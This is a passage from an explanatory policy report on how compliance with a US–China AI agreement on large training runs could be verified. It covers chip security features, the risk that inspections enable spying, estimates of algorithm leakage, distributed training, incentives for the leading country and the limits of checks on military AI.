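| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of what they run | Some chips can run approved code on private data | Protection against governments, and ways to recognise disguised models and data |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | Mostly designs and related technology | Suitable taps, redesigned network equipment and methods of analysis |
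| Physical sensors | Devices measure power use or heat, and trusted computers repeat some jobs | Ordinary meters, and early methods for repeating jobs | Tamper-proof equipment, trusted computers and tests for fake records |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely | Established methods | Evidence that they work against a determined state |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Established methods | Evidence that a well-prepared group could not lie successfully |
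| National intelligence | States use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | In use | Ways to convince other countries without revealing sources |

The chip features came closest to a working technical system. The UK AI Security Institute used them in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit, to test an AI model confidentially. But Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's products of this kind in 2024. Engineers often cannot repair hardware flaws after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

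Six layers of verification may provide less protection than they seem to. If each had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation and worked independently, at least one would catch it 98 percent of the time. But a small, loyal team working on undeclared chips might defeat all three layers that depend on people. If the six layers amounted to only three independent checks, that chance would fall to 88 percent. The cheater can also choose where to cheat, so strong checks at declared data centres would not make up for weak checks on hidden ones.

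### What the checks would reveal

Daley first warns that Coe and Vaynman's trade-off applies to data centres. To establish the size of a training run, inspectors might ask how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. From the answers, inspectors would also learn how quickly the country could increase its computing power and which sites support its armed forces.

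His second warning takes up Vaynman's point that better monitoring can mean better spying. Even if each report confirms only that a laboratory is complying, a series of them might show how often it runs experiments. A rival could combine the reports with job advertisements and satellite images to work out when the next model is due. It could also keep the reports and analyse them again in a few years with better AI.

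Cryptography may reduce this problem. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes methods that let one country run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is genuine without revealing the data. Daley wants agreements to have "filterability", meaning that the host can check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow tasks, but he thinks nobody has shown that this would work for a whole agreement against a hostile government.

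The amount of openness also affects how much help a secret project would get. Some AI forecasters who favour a US–China agreement have guessed how much of the progress in algorithms would leak under three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who sees the research | Guess at the share that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Open research | Nearly everything is public except the weights, much of the training data and a few other details | 67% |
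| Filtered reports | American and Chinese auditors work inside the secure area and publish edited reports, and researchers can go home | 47% |
| Sealed sites | Researchers and auditors live on site and cannot communicate with the outside | 14% |

To see what these percentages might mean, suppose a year of research lets developers train an equally good model with a quarter of the compute. Suppose also that leaking all of the improvements would quadruple a secret project's efficiency, and leaking half would double it. A hidden group of 30,000 chips would then do the work of about 76,000 if research were open, 58,000 if reports were filtered and 36,000 if sites were sealed.

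The forecasters admit that they are not security experts, and their percentages are very rough. They still prefer open research, because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects. If outsiders could read the research, they could point out dangers that a few auditors might miss, and companies would have less reason to race for algorithms they could not keep to themselves. To make the weights harder to steal, research sites could limit outgoing data to about one megabyte a second. At that speed, a 2-terabyte model would take 23 days to copy, even if nothing else left the site.

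This argument depends on inspectors finding hidden chips. If they could miss 1 percent of the world's chips, publishing every new algorithm would help a cheater a great deal. Governments are also unlikely to let a rival read nearly all their AI research, and an agreement like Daley's does not need them to, because it requires only declarations.

### Who decides what is good enough

Daley's third warning is that governments decide politically whether verification is adequate. During the talks on banning nuclear tests, experts found that a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed that this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to build the cavity and hide the work. Both sides made technical arguments, but they could not determine scientifically how much risk to accept. The 1963 dispute over whether to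 allow three inspections or seven was similar.

People will have the same argument about how large a hidden training run inspectors must be able to detect. Daley expects the three problems to reinforce one another. A government that fears spying limits access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. The agreement's opponents on the other side use that doubt to demand closer inspections, which make the first government more afraid of spying.

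He suggests that experts test possible ways of cheating under agreed assumptions and publish how uncertain their results are, but not instructions for cheating. That would at least make it harder to argue that verification is impossible just because someone can imagine a way to cheat.

Panda and McKeon draw a similar lesson from nuclear practice, that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. A government that insists on finding every hidden chip will never sign an agreement. They also call definitions and mechanics "really annoying (and critical)". For example, if a company stops a training run just below the threshold and later continues training the same model, the agreement has to say whether that is one run or two, because companies could evade the threshold if it counted as two.

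Panda and McKeon want technical work to start now, even if an agreement seems unlikely, and propose an exchange between verification experts. The history of the nuclear test ban supports their advice, because an international group of scientists spent about two decades developing and testing methods that the 1996 treaty later used. Daley thinks there will not be that much time for AI, so he recommends short rounds of joint testing that could begin unofficially.

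Technology may matter more than Panda and McKeon suggest when they call politics the main obstacle. Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties* argues that nuclear limits came about largely because engineers built the tools to check them. Better satellites helped produce the 1972 agreement on strategic weapons, but the INF Treaty's inspections also required the Soviets to change their minds. AI verification seems to need both technical and political progress, since the tools are unfinished and the two governments have so far agreed only to talk.

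### Efficient algorithms and scattered training

The most obvious technical objection is that compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. In a 2024 study of language models, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. If that continued for two years, a developer could match a model trained at the threshold with 1.25 × 10^26 operations. The 30,000 hidden chips in the table could perform that many operations in about four months.

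Governments could lower the threshold, but then inspectors would have to monitor many more companies. Models can also improve without another large training run, for example when a developer gives them more time to reason before they answer.

A state could also make a training run harder to detect by spreading it over many small sites. In 2023 Google DeepMind published a method in which separate groups of chips exchange updates about 500 times less often than usual. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a similar approach to train a model across three continents. That model was tiny compared with the leading ones, but a government might accept the higher cost and slower training.

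Baker and colleagues accept that an agreement could not keep a capability out of reach forever. They think inspectors should watch the most advanced models so that other countries have time to prepare before similar ones spread. This approach suits an agreement meant to give early warning, but a permanent ban on dangerous models would require much more than counting chips.

NIPP (2026), a paper from the American think tank National Institute for Public Policy, objects to the whole approach. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability and that the real competition is over compute, factories, talent and energy, which arms control was never designed to limit. But inspectors have long monitored industrial materials, such as the uranium that the IAEA tracks in civilian plants. Daley's agreement also would not cap anything. The objection is stronger against a treaty that tried to limit each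 country's total AI capability.

### A leader may have no reason to join

Daley concedes that a country expecting a lasting and decisive lead has no reason to warn its rival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader would lose 200 by joining the agreement if its lead would otherwise have become permanent. If the lead would have been temporary, the leader would gain 50, because it would not have to respond to surprises in a hurry. It should then join only if it thinks the chance of a permanent lead is below one in five. The country that is behind would gladly sign in either case.

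Better sensors will not remove this problem. A country in the lead might still join if it doubted that its advantage would last, or feared that its rival would steal the model or attack before the lead became decisive. Baker and colleagues point out that frightening events can change what governments want, as the Cuban missile crisis did. If either government became convinced that the first country to reach a certain level of AI would stay ahead permanently, an agreement like Daley's would probably fail.

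### Checking training says little about military use

Training many military AI systems takes too little compute to reach the threshold. If an army needed 10^21 operations to train a model that recognises vehicles from a drone, a single server with eight H100s could do it in less than four days, and the total would be one-millionth of the threshold. An army could also take a large civilian model that its developer had properly declared and adapt it for choosing targets with very little extra compute.

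Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* suggests starting with a system that tracks only the compute each country uses for military AI. Military compute would be hard to separate from civilian compute, because armed forces buy models and computing time from private companies. Even a perfect record of how an army trained a model would not show whether an officer must approve each strike.

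Military planners could still learn something useful from the declarations. Maven reportedly ran the commercial model Claude, so a new general-purpose model may soon have military uses even if nobody trained it for war. Advance notice of a very large training run would give a rival time to prepare for what the model might do, such as finding flaws in the rival's military networks, though it would not reveal which weapons would use the model.
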